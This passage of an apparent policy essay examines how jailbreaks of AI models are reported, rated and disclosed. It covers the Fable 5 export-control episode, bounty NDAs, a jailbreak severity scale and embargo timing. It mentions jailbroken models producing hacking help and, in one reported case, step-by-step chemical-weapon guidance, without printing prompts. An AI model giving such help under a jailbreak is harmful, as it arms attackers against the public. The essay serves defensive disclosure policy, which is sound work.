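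The letter is weaker evidence about the flaw than its list of signatories suggests. Moussouris wrote that her fellow signatories hadn't read Amazon's paper, and many of them work for companies that benefit from access to strong models. But their point about lost tools doesn't depend on the paper, and people who repair software for a living are qualified to make it. The loss also affected people outside security teams. Nolan quotes the British MP Al Carns as saying that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable when it became unavailable.

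The last harm is harder to see because it consists of reports that people never make. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the directive could discourage labs from being open with the government about their models. According to a source close to Anthropic, the company had told officials about Fable's launch several times and they hadn't objected. Labs may conclude that such openness gains them little. People who find flaws may also hold back, as Pliny the Liberator did a month later when he withheld a jailbreak for fear of more bans. An Axios source close to the administration criticized Anthropic for consulting Moussouris, whom officials considered a "radical Democrat". Developers will be slower to seek second opinions if doing so gets them into trouble.

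### When a finder shouldn't wait

Rescorla's inequality compares publishing a flaw with keeping quiet, but a similar one fits this choice. Let h be the extra harm per day that attackers could do with the flaw, beyond what other available tools already allow, and d the number of days by which the government's involvement would shorten the exposure. Let q be the probability that the government overreacts and L the harm if it does. Telling the government before the developer has had time to respond then reduces expected harm only if

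h × d > q × L

If Anthropic's tests are a fair guide, h was close to zero for Amazon's finding, so even a small chance of a shutdown outweighed the benefit. If a jailbreak let anyone with a Fable account run autonomous attacks as Mythos can, h would be so large that saving a single day might justify a considerable risk of overreaction.

The finder has to estimate h when it knows least about the flaw. The quickest check is to try the same tasks on a few older public models, which takes hours. Amazon's researchers had already included Opus in their tests, so they had part of this comparison. It isn't public whether Jassy or Bessent knew about it.

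The finder also has some control over q. A phone call from one of the country's best-known executives to a cabinet secretary conveys alarm but almost no detail. A written report to CAISI would have reached people who could run the tests themselves. Anthropic says the US government helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, so some government staff already knew the model. If technical staff had assessed Amazon's finding first, officials would at least have understood it before anyone issued an ultimatum.

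A finder should therefore tell a government at once if attackers are already using the flaw to do serious harm. It should also do so if the flaw gives attackers a dangerous ability they can't get elsewhere and the developer can't or won't contain it within hours. In both cases the finder should tell the developer at the same time, since the developer can usually act fastest. If the finder suspects that the developer is playing down a less urgent finding, it should ask a technical agency for a second opinion after a few days rather than go over the developer's head on the second day.

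By this standard, Jassy shouldn't have raised the finding with the White House on 11 June, unless officials had asked him about Fable. If they had, he was right to answer, but he should have added that Anthropic had only just received the report and that nobody had yet shown that Fable did anything other models couldn't. He couldn't have known that the government would respond with export controls, but he must have known about its feud with Anthropic, and that should have made him more careful.

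Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that the episode showed the risks of the government's "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", CyberScoop reported. Reporting the flaw would have been much safer if the government had a settled procedure for handling such reports.

### Anthropic's promises to the government

When the controls ended, Anthropic promised to investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly and notify the appropriate officials. It also promised to share the safeguards it builds in response, so that the government can test them independently, and to send officials its threat reports before publishing them. It promised the government earlier pre-release access to models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security. It also opened a programme on the bug-reporting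 site HackerOne for jailbreaks of Fable.

Anthropic hasn't defined "significant" or set a deadline for notification, so it's hard to say which findings it would pass on. But if it keeps its promise, a rival that finds a serious flaw in Claude has less need to contact the government separately. The rival can ask Anthropic whether it has reported the flaw, and go to CAISI itself if it hasn't. The drawback for researchers who distrust the government is that Anthropic may now pass on their private reports even if they object.

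### The vulnerability clearinghouse

Anthropic also agreed to join a federal clearinghouse that the president had ordered on 2 June, a week before Fable's launch. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directed the Treasury secretary to set it up with the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA. Its job is to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, confirm them, and help prioritise and distribute patches. Companies take part voluntarily.

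The same order provides for a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government early access to their most capable models. Under its terms, that provision cannot be read as authorizing compulsory licensing. Ten days later, the export controls, imposed under different powers, made Anthropic seek approval anyway. One person familiar with the matter told Axios the result was a "de-facto licensing regime". The Decoder suggests that Anthropic annoyed officials by launching before the voluntary scheme existed, but the order gave officials 60 days to design the scheme and contained no request that developers wait.

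The government launched the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July. The order and the White House (2026) announcement mention only software vulnerabilities, although Axios had expected the clearinghouse to handle reports of jailbreaks. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but can't require them, and that the administration hadn't said which agency would run it from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data.

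Moussouris doubts that a lack of reports is the problem. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, she noted that software maintainers had patched only 97 of the nearly 1,600 confirmed bugs on Anthropic's disclosure dashboard. AI finds bugs much faster than people can fix them, and a central store of unfixed bugs is an attractive target for thieves.

Gold Eagle as it stands is poorly suited to handling jailbreaks. Only the developer can change a hosted model, so the clearinghouse would have no patch to distribute, and a stolen collection of working jailbreaks might be useful against several companies' models. The government could help by providing a quick, independent judgement of how dangerous a reported jailbreak is. CAISI can already test models for that, so it is a better place to send jailbreak reports.

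## Where to report a jailbreak, on what terms, and how severity is rated

Amazon had invested billions in Anthropic and could presumably reach the right people there with one call. Most people who find a jailbreak depend on whatever reporting channel the developer offers, and these channels are poor. In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only large American developers with programmes that took jailbreak reports. The programmes for the most dangerous jailbreaks required a non-disclosure agreement, which could stop the finder from warning other developers whose models had the same flaw. Developers also judged the severity of each report themselves, mostly by rules they kept private. Anthropic has proposed a public scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking. This is an improvement, but developers would still rate jailbreaks of their own models, and a jailbreak scores lower if its finder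 keeps it confidential.

### What each developer accepts

Barton-Cooper and Gleave compared the developers' reporting channels in August 2026. The table combines their findings with the terms of Anthropic's general bug bounty, which pays for reports of security flaws. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Developer | Where a jailbreak report can go | Terms |
|---|---|---|
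| OpenAI | CBRN bounty, for accepted applicants | NDA covers prompts, answers, findings and messages |
| Anthropic | CBRN bounty, for accepted applicants | No disclosure without consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic | Programme for hacking jailbreaks of Fable 5, open to anyone | Unpaid; no NDA; publication once the timing is agreed |
| Anthropic | Email address for other jailbreaks | Outside the general bounty |
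| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal form | No promise of action |
| Meta | Excluded from its disclosure programme | None |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Email address for safety problems | Outside its bounty |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that someone outside the bounty programs who finds a CBRN jailbreak has nowhere safe to send it. That slightly overstates the problem at Anthropic, which invites jailbreak reports by email. But Anthropic's general bounty terms exclude jailbreaks, so it's unclear whether the promises in those terms, such as a reply within three business days, apply to jailbreak reports.

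Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's reporting tools. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement. On the legal form, users have to explain why the content is unlawful in their country and are warned that Google may do nothing. Neither tool has room to explain how the jailbreak works, which an engineer would need to know. Google also runs a bounty for AI flaws, but Longpre and colleagues found that it accepts only three of the four kinds of prompt attack it defines and sends complaints about harmful content elsewhere.

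Google excludes jailbreaks because it considers fixing them long-term work, a view Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute. Even if Google is right, slow repairs justify a long embargo rather than refusing the report. A developer that needs six months to retrain a model can still search its logs for the technique and close the accounts of people using it to do harm.

The contrast between Anthropic's own programmes is harder to explain. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute it to outside pressure, since Anthropic opened the hacking programme after the government's controls on Fable 5 and had faced nothing similar over biology. Anthropic might answer that a leaked bioweapon jailbreak could do far more harm than a leaked hacking one. That would justify keeping the prompts secret, but it's a weak reason to bar someone from mentioning, years later, that a flaw existed and Anthropic fixed it.

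### A report that nobody answered

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, using the address listed in the company's bounty terms for problems with its models. He attached screenshots of several very harmful answers, including redacted evidence that the model had given clear, step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

This is his account, and xAI may have fixed the flaw without writing back. Even so, a finder who gets no reply can't tell whether it is safe to publish. Piao, Li and Woods describe an earlier case in which a team told several companies about an attack on their language software and heard little back, and most of the companies left it unfixed at the time.

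Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that labs ignore reports partly because they fear lawsuits. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a developer's own records of a risk could help plaintiffs prove negligence, so a lab may prefer not to acknowledge a report. As a sign that labs worry about liability, Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite OpenAI's support in April 2026 for a bill limiting developers' liability for mass harm, which OpenAI later walked back. But that isn't evidence that any lab ignored a report for this reason, and having too few staff to read reports would explain the silence just as well. Ignoring a report is also a poor legal defence, because the finder keeps a dated copy.

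The companies that exclude jailbreaks did worse in one third-party test. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) measured how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. However, the UK's AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol that same month. Four models are too few to show that better channels lead to better safeguards, and a company that cares about jailbreaks will probably invest in both. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so the test isn't independent support for his argument about channels.

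### How one NDA blocks the next warning

Suppose a researcher joins OpenAI's bounty, signs the NDA and submits a universal jailbreak. A week later she discovers that it also works on Gemini, which leaves Google's customers exposed. Warning Google might breach her contract with OpenAI, because she would have to describe the prompts and technique she submitted, and under OpenAI's terms "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA".

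Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the legal position ambiguous, which is probably enough to keep most people quiet. The researcher could have avoided the problem by warning Google before she signed the NDA, but only if she already knew that the jailbreak worked on Google's model too. The NDAs also restrict what finders can tell governments. A rival lab would be in an even stranger position, because it would need the confidential finding to fix its own model.

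Anthropic's general bounty terms handle this better, though the wording is awkward. They bar finders from revealing a flaw's existence to any third party without Anthropic's written permission, but Anthropic also promises never to restrict reports of similar flaws in other organisations' services. Together, these terms seem to mean that a finder can tell OpenAI about the flaw in OpenAI's model but shouldn't mention Claude, which is enough for a useful warning. Anthropic (2026) went further in the terms of a programme it closed in May, asking finders to send a separate report to every affected AI company. It should restore that request, since a finder who has just reported one flaw may not think to check other models.

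There is a good argument for some confidentiality. If someone posts a working bioweapon jailbreak before the developer can block it, people could use it that day. But strict NDAs drive finders away. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign one just to tell an organisation what is wrong with it. When OpenAI advertised a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, a Hacker News commenter wrote that the work suited his interests but that the NDA was a lot to ask. People like him may post their jailbreaks publicly instead, which the NDA is supposed to prevent.

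Barton-Cooper and Gleave would limit NDAs to full prompts and harmful answers. Researchers could describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed, and could tell governments and other affected developers at any time. The narrower NDA would keep most of the safety benefit, because the prompts and answers are the parts an attacker can use.

### What a safe harbour covers

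Anthropic's general terms include a safe harbour against legal action. This is useful, but it fits jailbreaks badly:

- Anthropic alone decides who acted in good faith.
- The promise concerns legal action and doesn't mention suspending accounts, which is probably the likelier penalty and would end a rival lab's testing.
- Researchers may exploit a flaw only as far as they need to prove it exists. One answer proves a software hole, but showing that a jailbreak is universal means getting many harmful answers.

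It's also uncertain whether someone who emails a jailbreak gets this protection at all, given that the programme excludes jailbreaks.

In 2025 Longpre and others proposed standard flaw reports and legal protection for outside testers. For jailbreaks, such protection should explicitly allow testers to collect enough harmful output to measure how widely the attack works, provided they store it securely and delete it afterwards. It should also cover competitors, because a lab won't let its staff probe a rival's model if the rival can treat every successful test as a breach of its usage policy.

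### How common these gaps are

The large labs' exclusions are typical of the industry. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products, chosen from lists by the research firm Gartner. They found no reporting channel at 96 of them, or 36%. Only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Where companies did address a kind of flaw, they differed a lot in what they accepted:

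| Kind of flaw | Share that accepted it |
|---|---|
| Breaches of ordinary security goals | 91% |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 90% |
| Adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) | 80% |
| Prompt injection (instructions hidden in what a model reads) | 71% |
| Harmful output | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 27% |
| Hallucination (made-up facts) | 17% |

By these figures, most such policies would cover the flaw that the Google-led team found when it extracted a layer of OpenAI's models, but nearly three-quarters of the companies would have ruled Zou and colleagues' jailbreaks out of scope. One explanation is that firms are used to flaws that expose data or property, and already have security teams for them. A jailbreak mainly endangers people outside the company, so there may be nobody inside who feels responsible for it.

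Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 public incidents involving 47 of the companies. Most incidents concerned harmful content, but the policies concentrated on technical flaws and tended to exclude the problems that the public most often noticed. Many firms in the sample only build on other companies' models. They have some excuse for rejecting reports of jailbreaks that they can't fix, but they could still forward the reports to the developer.

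### One report for many recipients

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, their common reporting form, because finders kept asking them where to report a flaw that affected several companies. Finders often had to fill in several forms with different questions. Among the 12 reporting systems they surveyed, the shortest form had seven fields and the longest had 53. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Many researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting routes.

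The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations in the summer of 2025, including staff of seven AI developers. Finders wanted a short form, but the people who receive reports wanted detail. Developers, for instance, need to know which version of the model the finder used and how they accessed it, while most forms collect only the model's name.

FLARE-AI starts with a few questions that classify the flaw, then shows only the fields relevant to that kind. Six fields are compulsory. The software turns the answers into a report in a standard format that other systems can read, and the finder chooses which developers, coordinators and public databases should receive it. Finders can also download the report and send it themselves, in which case FLARE-AI stores nothing.

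This would save a finder a lot of typing, but it can't make a developer answer. It also makes it easier to send a working weapons jailbreak to a public database by mistake, because a finder might tick every box. For a dangerous jailbreak, the finder should choose only the affected developers and CERT/CC, and tell each recipient who else has received it.

### The proposed clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would do more than forward reports. It would:

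1. accept reports all year from people whose identity it had checked;
2. grade them on one scale, with help from outside specialists;
3. tell every affected lab and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo;
4. pay finders from a fund supplied by the labs, help them publish afterwards, and release statistics on how quickly each lab fixes its flaws.

The last item may be the most valuable. Outsiders currently can't distinguish a lab that ignores reports from one that receives none. If the clearinghouse published each developer's typical time to fix a reported flaw, customers could tell the two apart.

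Gleave's organisation tests models for several developers before release and has personal contacts at others. He and Barton-Cooper write that labs still dispute how severe its findings are, set their own timetables and don't guarantee to act. If a well-connected tester gets this response, a clearinghouse with no power over the labs might not do much better just by asking. It would need to publish unanswered reports by date and company, as CERT/CC can.

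The clearinghouse would also hold a collection of working jailbreaks that thieves would want. It could reduce that risk by deleting prompts once every affected developer had confirmed a fix. Its dependence on money from the companies it grades is harder to solve, though fixed annual fees would at least stop labs from punishing a bad grade by withholding a payment. People in the existing bounties couldn't use the clearinghouse until their NDAs changed.

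### The Frontier Model Forum

Large labs already have a private channel for sharing jailbreaks through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), listed its members in congressional testimony as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, they signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks; threats, such as attempts to break into models; and dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons.

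The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* makes clear that sharing is voluntary. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and that this helped them make their models safer. So the channel works, but without numbers or dates, outsiders can't tell whether members share most of what they find or only what doesn't disadvantage them. A commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* pointed out that the full agreement isn't public, so it's unclear how anyone enforces it.

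One use of the agreement that reached the press protected the labs' business as well as the public. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing ways to detect Chinese companies that copied their models by training on the models' answers, according to *Frontier Model Forum*, an article that draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Labs have an obvious reason to cooperate against copying but less incentive to tell a competitor how to fix its model, so figures on that second use of the agreement most need publishing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also ask for such figures.

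A member that finds a jailbreak in another member's model should probably use this channel, because it avoids the bounties' NDAs and the search for the right contact. The channel won't help with SpaceXAI, DeepSeek or Moonshot, which aren't members. Google's model broke for under $300 in FAR.AI's test even though Google belongs to the Forum, so membership doesn't guarantee that a company acts on what it learns.

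Antitrust law, which restricts agreements that reduce competition, may limit what members share, but explaining a jailbreak to a competitor doesn't fix prices or divide up customers. In 2014 the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. That statement applies more clearly to jailbreaks that help with hacking than to ones that help with chemical weapons. Labs would take a greater legal risk if they agreed to delay their models until all of them had a fix, or to keep quiet about each other's failures. Sending a competitor a warning doesn't involve any such agreement, so antitrust law is a poor reason to withhold one.

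The labs evidently want more legal certainty. The Frontier Model Forum worked with its members' lawyers to define the scope of sharing, and in an issue brief (2026) it called for clearer "frameworks and protections" for companies that share. Governments could easily provide that certainty by stating that a private warning about a flaw is lawful.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anyone who receives a jailbreak report has to decide how urgent it is. The dispute over Fable 5 showed that this is hard when people use "jailbreak" for very different flaws. After Fable's return, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with five bands: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Each band is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

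The band depends on four scores:

- Capability gain measures how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score is for output at the level of an expert, or that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences.
- Breadth measures how many kinds of target or attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponisation measures how little work and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn the known technique into a working attack.
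- Discoverability measures how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public technique gets full marks. One that an ordinary team of testers could find falls in the middle, according to IT Brief New Zealand.

The assessor adds the scores to get a provisional band. They can raise it, for instance if no fix is likely soon, but can't lower it.

Adding might seem an odd way to combine such different things. It makes more sense if each point stands for a multiplication of the danger by some factor r. With scores g, b, w and d,

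danger ∝ r^(g + b + w + d) = r^g × r^b × r^w × r^d

On this reading, a score of zero multiplies the danger by 1, so the other scores still have their full effect. That would be wrong for capability gain, because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new adds no danger, however easy it is to use. Anthropic therefore makes an exception when capability gain is zero, and stops scoring and rates the jailbreak CJS-0.

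Anthropic illustrates the effect with Log4Shell, a severe hole in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model into finding the hole that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. If a jailbroken model finds it today, the gain is zero, because every security scanner already detects it. The gain depends on what attackers can do without the model, which changes over time, so a CJS rating needs a date.

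### Rating Amazon's finding

The ratings in this table are an outsider's estimate from the public evidence about Amazon's report, and neither company has endorsed them.

| Measure | Evidence | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Eight other models, one small and old, produced the same exploit demonstration | Zero |
| Breadth | Worked on several programs, but for one kind of task | Low |
| Ease of weaponisation | Researchers needed several manual steps | Low |
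| Discoverability | Asking for repairs instead of a review is easy to think of | Medium, then high once the press described it |

The first row is enough to rate the finding CJS-0, at least for the code that Amazon tried. Anyone recording a zero should first try the technique on the hardest tasks the model can do.

With the scale in front of them, officials in June 2026 would have known which question mattered most. The scale would not have ended the argument over severity, which CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, described as contested.

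### When developers grade themselves

Anthropic ran the comparison that gives Amazon's finding a zero. It may well have done so fairly, but it had a model to get back on sale. The rule against lowering a rating doesn't help, because it applies only after the first scoring. A developer that wanted a low rating could test the jailbreak on easy tasks, find that older models can do them too, and stop testing.

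Letting the finder grade the flaw instead would be no better, because a rival has the opposite incentive. An agency such as CAISI could run the comparison when the two disagree. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that finders should be able to appeal to an independent expert. If the developer overruled the expert, its leadership would have to sign the decision, which would appear in published statistics. An appeal process like this seems a sensible minimum, since it adds no burden when developers grade honestly.

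A jailbreak that works on many companies' models could score close to zero on all of them. Anthropic measures capability gain against tools that are already publicly available, which in Amazon's case included other companies' models. If every developer used this comparison, each could argue that its own flaw adds little because attackers can get the same help from a competitor. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a scheme that instead raises the score with the number of models and vendors affected. The CJS scale could avoid the problem by excluding from the comparison any model that helps only when someone uses the same jailbreak on it.

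### When discretion lowers the score

Anthropic's draft gives a technique zero for discoverability if finding it takes months of specialist work "and/or" if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Confidentiality alone is apparently enough, even for a technique that an amateur could find. The same jailbreak would therefore get a higher severity score if its finder posted it online than if they reported it privately. If developers use the score to set bounties or decide what to fix first, they will reward people for posting jailbreaks publicly instead of reporting them privately.

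The rule has some logic, because anyone can use a public jailbreak immediately, which makes it more urgent. But a developer can't know that the reporter is the only person who has the technique. Before Google's researchers reported the trick that made ChatGPT leak training data, several people had already come across it, so a score of zero would have been wrong from the start.

Software companies separate these questions. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates how severe a flaw is, EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit it soon, and SSVC helps organisations decide how quickly to act. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* treats all three as examples that AI companies can learn from. The CJS scale could score discoverability by how hard it would be for a stranger to find the technique, and let confidentiality affect only the deadline for a fix.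 A private report would then get the same severity rating as a public post but give the developer more time to respond.

There is still time to make this change. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own CVSS-style system, which grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*). If all six members adopt it, finders will at least be able to compare one developer's rating with another's. A similar scale for biological and chemical jailbreaks is more urgent, because finders can report those only under the strictest NDAs.

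## How long to wait and whom else to tell

A severity rating helps a developer decide how fast to work, but the finder still has to choose a publication date and decide whom else to tell before then. Software security teams have written rules for this. Google and Anthropic both tightened theirs in November 2026 because AI has made it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw while the finder waits. But both companies wrote their rules for software, and the rules only partly apply to flaws in a rival's model. For a jailbreak of a hosted model, 30 days looks like a sensible default. Deployers need to know sooner what precautions they can take, but most don't need the jailbreak method, and giving it to them makes a leak much more likely.

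### What the published policies promise

Project Zero, the Google team whose deadline angered Microsoft in 2015, looks for security holes in widely used software. From 2021 it gave a company 90 days to fix a flaw, and users 30 days from the fix's release to install it. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced a simpler rule that took effect on 13 November. The team now publishes 90 days after its report, whether or not a fix exists, and will shorten this to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. A company that ships a fix on day 47 currently gains from the change, because the details come out on day 90 instead of day 77, but one that takes the full 90 days loses the extra 30.

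CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets a 45-day wait before public disclosure, whether or not a patch is available. The period starts when CERT/CC first tries to contact the company, so the company gains no time by not replying.

For reports it sends from 1 January 2027, Anthropic will reduce its wait from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for all others, according to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). Under the full rules, in Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a company that is making progress can ask for 14 more days. If a company hasn't answered within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator. Once a patch is out, Anthropic generally waits 30 days before publishing full technical details.

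OpenAI refuses to commit to a timetable. Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), it usually publishes only with the vendor's consent, but it may go ahead without consent if:

- there is credible evidence that attackers are using the flaw;
- the vendor can't be reached, doesn't respond, or seems unlikely to act;
- publication is essential to protect OpenAI, its users, third parties or the public interest;
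- the law requires it.

It may also tell government bodies without the vendor's consent. These exceptions are broad enough to justify publishing in many cases, yet they give the vendor no date to plan around. Between rivals this is awkward, because early publication will look like an attempt to hurt a competitor. In an FAQ last updated in July 2025, Project Zero (2019) recalled that Google's researchers had let vendors set the timetable for over a decade, during which many fixes took more than six months and some never came.

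| Organisation | Usual wait | If attackers are using the flaw | What the policy covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | 90 days, falling to 60 and then 30 | 7 days | Software and hardware |
| CERT/CC | 45 days | May publish sooner | Vulnerabilities that people report to it, which have included jailbreaks |
| Anthropic | 90 days; 30 or 45 from January 2027 | 7 days | Open-source software, and closed software it has permission to test |
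| OpenAI | None stated | May publish at once | Open-source and other companies' software |

Neither lab's policy mentions jailbreaks, deception or any other model behaviour. OpenAI's covers flaws that its staff come across while using "third-party software and systems", which could include a rival's model, but its examples are ordinary software bugs. If Anthropic found a universal jailbreak in an OpenAI model, its outbound policy wouldn't commit it to waiting 30 days, or to publishing at all. OpenAI's policy also says the company generally won't take part in bug bounties, which would help with model flaws because it should keep the company free of the non-disclosure agreements that come with them.

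### The chance that someone else finds it

Suppose other people find a flaw at a steady rate λ. The chance that at least one of them finds it during a wait of length T is

1 − e^(−λT)

The table uses two invented rates to show how much this matters. In the first column, someone else has a 10% chance of finding the flaw within a year, and in the second, a 50% chance of finding it within a month.

| Wait | Chance at 10% a year | Chance at 50% a month |
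|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.2% | 15% |
| 30 days | 0.9% | 50% |
| 45 days | 1.3% | 65% |
| 90 days | 2.6% | 87.5% |

Waiting 90 days instead of 30 makes little difference at the slower rate of rediscovery, but at the faster rate, a finder who waits 90 days should assume that someone else knows about the flaw.

Two studies from 2017 estimated how often someone else finds the same software flaw. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, RAND) examined a private collection of exploits and estimated that outsiders would discover about 5.7% of the underlying flaws within a year. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, Harvard) looked for duplicate reports in public bug records and put the figure at 15% to 20%. At a steady rate, the risk over 90 days would be about 1.4% by the first estimate and 4% to 5% by the second. The estimates probably differ partly because people who stockpile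 exploits prefer flaws that others are unlikely to find, whereas bug hunters often search the same popular programs with similar tools.

Both studies are now badly out of date. Silvanovich reports that Project Zero finds several vulnerabilities a week in targets where it once found a few a year. This is only one expert team, but attackers have probably sped up too. Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve, but gives no figure. The rediscovery rate has therefore risen, but nobody has published a good estimate of how much.

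There isn't even an old estimate of how often jailbreaks are rediscovered. Such an estimate could also mislead, because an attacker can use any jailbreak that works, not just the one already found. If a model has dozens of universal jailbreaks, keeping one secret protects few people, even if no one else is likely to find it. The length of an embargo therefore matters most for a model that is hard to break.

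### When another week is worth waiting

Rescorla compared publishing a flaw with never publishing it, which doesn't tell a finder how long an embargo should last. A small change to his model does. Let f be the chance that a working fix arrives in the next week, and r the chance that an attacker finds the flaw in that week. If the fix arrives, publication becomes nearly harmless, which saves C_pub. If an attacker gets there first, secret attacks cost C_priv. Another week is therefore worth waiting if

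f × C_pub > r × C_priv

At the faster rate in the table, r is about 15% a week. If the developer has a 10% chance of finishing its fix in a given week, the finder should wait only if public attacks would do more than 1.5 times as much harm as secret ones. If the chance of a fix is 50%, waiting is worthwhile even if public attacks would do only a third as much harm. If the developer has stopped working on the flaw, f is zero and there is no reason to wait for a fix, though there may still be a reason never to publish the prompts.

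Severity doesn't affect this comparison, because a flaw that is ten times as dangerous multiplies both C_pub and C_priv by ten. This supports Silvanovich, who doesn't use severity to set deadlines because it affects how much harm attackers can do but not how likely they are to find the flaw. Anthropic gives vendors less time for serious flaws, which could still be right if vendors can drop other work to fix them or if attackers look harder for them. For a jailbreak, severity seems more useful for deciding how much the finder should publish than for deciding when to publish.

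Deadlines help mainly by making companies more likely to fix flaws quickly. Of the 1,927 flaws that Project Zero counted between February 2015 and July 2025, companies fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 during a 14-day grace period. The team published only 60 without a fix. It's hard to know how many companies would have been as quick without a deadline, but the same researchers described a much worse record from before they set deadlines.

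A deadline is less effective when the people who must fix the flaw are already overwhelmed. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had patched 629 of them to its knowledge. Some serious reports had passed their 90-day deadline unpublished, and Anthropic gave those maintainers 30 more days. In *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, Zorz (2026) points out that these flaws had already outlasted a deadline three times as long. Companies told Project Zero they had a similar fear, that a vendor that knows it can't meet a deadline may not try.

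A large AI lab that receives one report from a competitor has less excuse for delay than a volunteer who receives a hundred. But vendors that received Project Zero's reports also raised the concern that a company may fix a flaw that has a deadline before a worse one that doesn't. A lab that sets a competitor a deadline for a minor jailbreak could pull the competitor's safety staff away from something more important, so it should be willing to move the date if the competitor can show that this is happening.

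### Why 30 days may be enough for a hosted model

Silvanovich (2026), in *How to fix a bug in a fix*, breaks software patching into stages: confirming the report, writing the fix, testing it, sometimes getting a partner's approval, delivering it to users, and getting them to restart their systems. A developer that hosts its own model can skip most of the later stages, but it still has to test the fix, because a new safety classifier may block innocent requests.

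In the 19 days that Fable 5 was offline, Anthropic trained a classifier against Amazon's technique and had government researchers test it. Anthropic was under extraordinary pressure and the technique was narrow, but 30 days still seems feasible for blocking a particular method. It isn't long enough for a flaw that requires retraining, such as ChatGPT's memorised text, which even the 90 days given to OpenAI were too few to fix. Project Zero has made exceptions for comparable problems. It waited 216 days before publishing Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of computer processors. Such exceptions are rare, with five in 12 years according to Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*.

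Fixed dates also suit models because the finder and the developer don't have to agree on what counts as fixed before the finder publishes. Project Zero used to exchange several messages with a vendor to settle whether a bug was fixed, but it no longer makes publication depend on the answer. If a jailbreak still works one time in fifty after the "fix", the two sides could argue for months about whether it's fixed. With a fixed date, the finder can publish on schedule and report the remaining success rate.

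Project Zero's argument that publishing an unfixed flaw rarely helps attackers much applies less well to jailbreaks. Project Zero reasons that most of its reports describe only one part of an attack, so an attacker would have to build the rest. But a universal jailbreak is often the whole attack, and anyone can paste it into a chat window. If a jailbreak is still unfixed at the deadline, the finder should therefore publish a general description and withhold the prompts.

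The team dropped the 30-day wait after a fix because attackers now use AI to work out a flaw from the patch almost immediately, so holding back the details protects nobody. But a developer that changes a model on its own servers doesn't release a patch for attackers to study. At most, they notice that something has stopped working. A short wait after the fix can therefore still help, especially where cloud resellers lag behind the developer, as Azure did in both 2023 and 2026.

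### Deployers the finder can't identify

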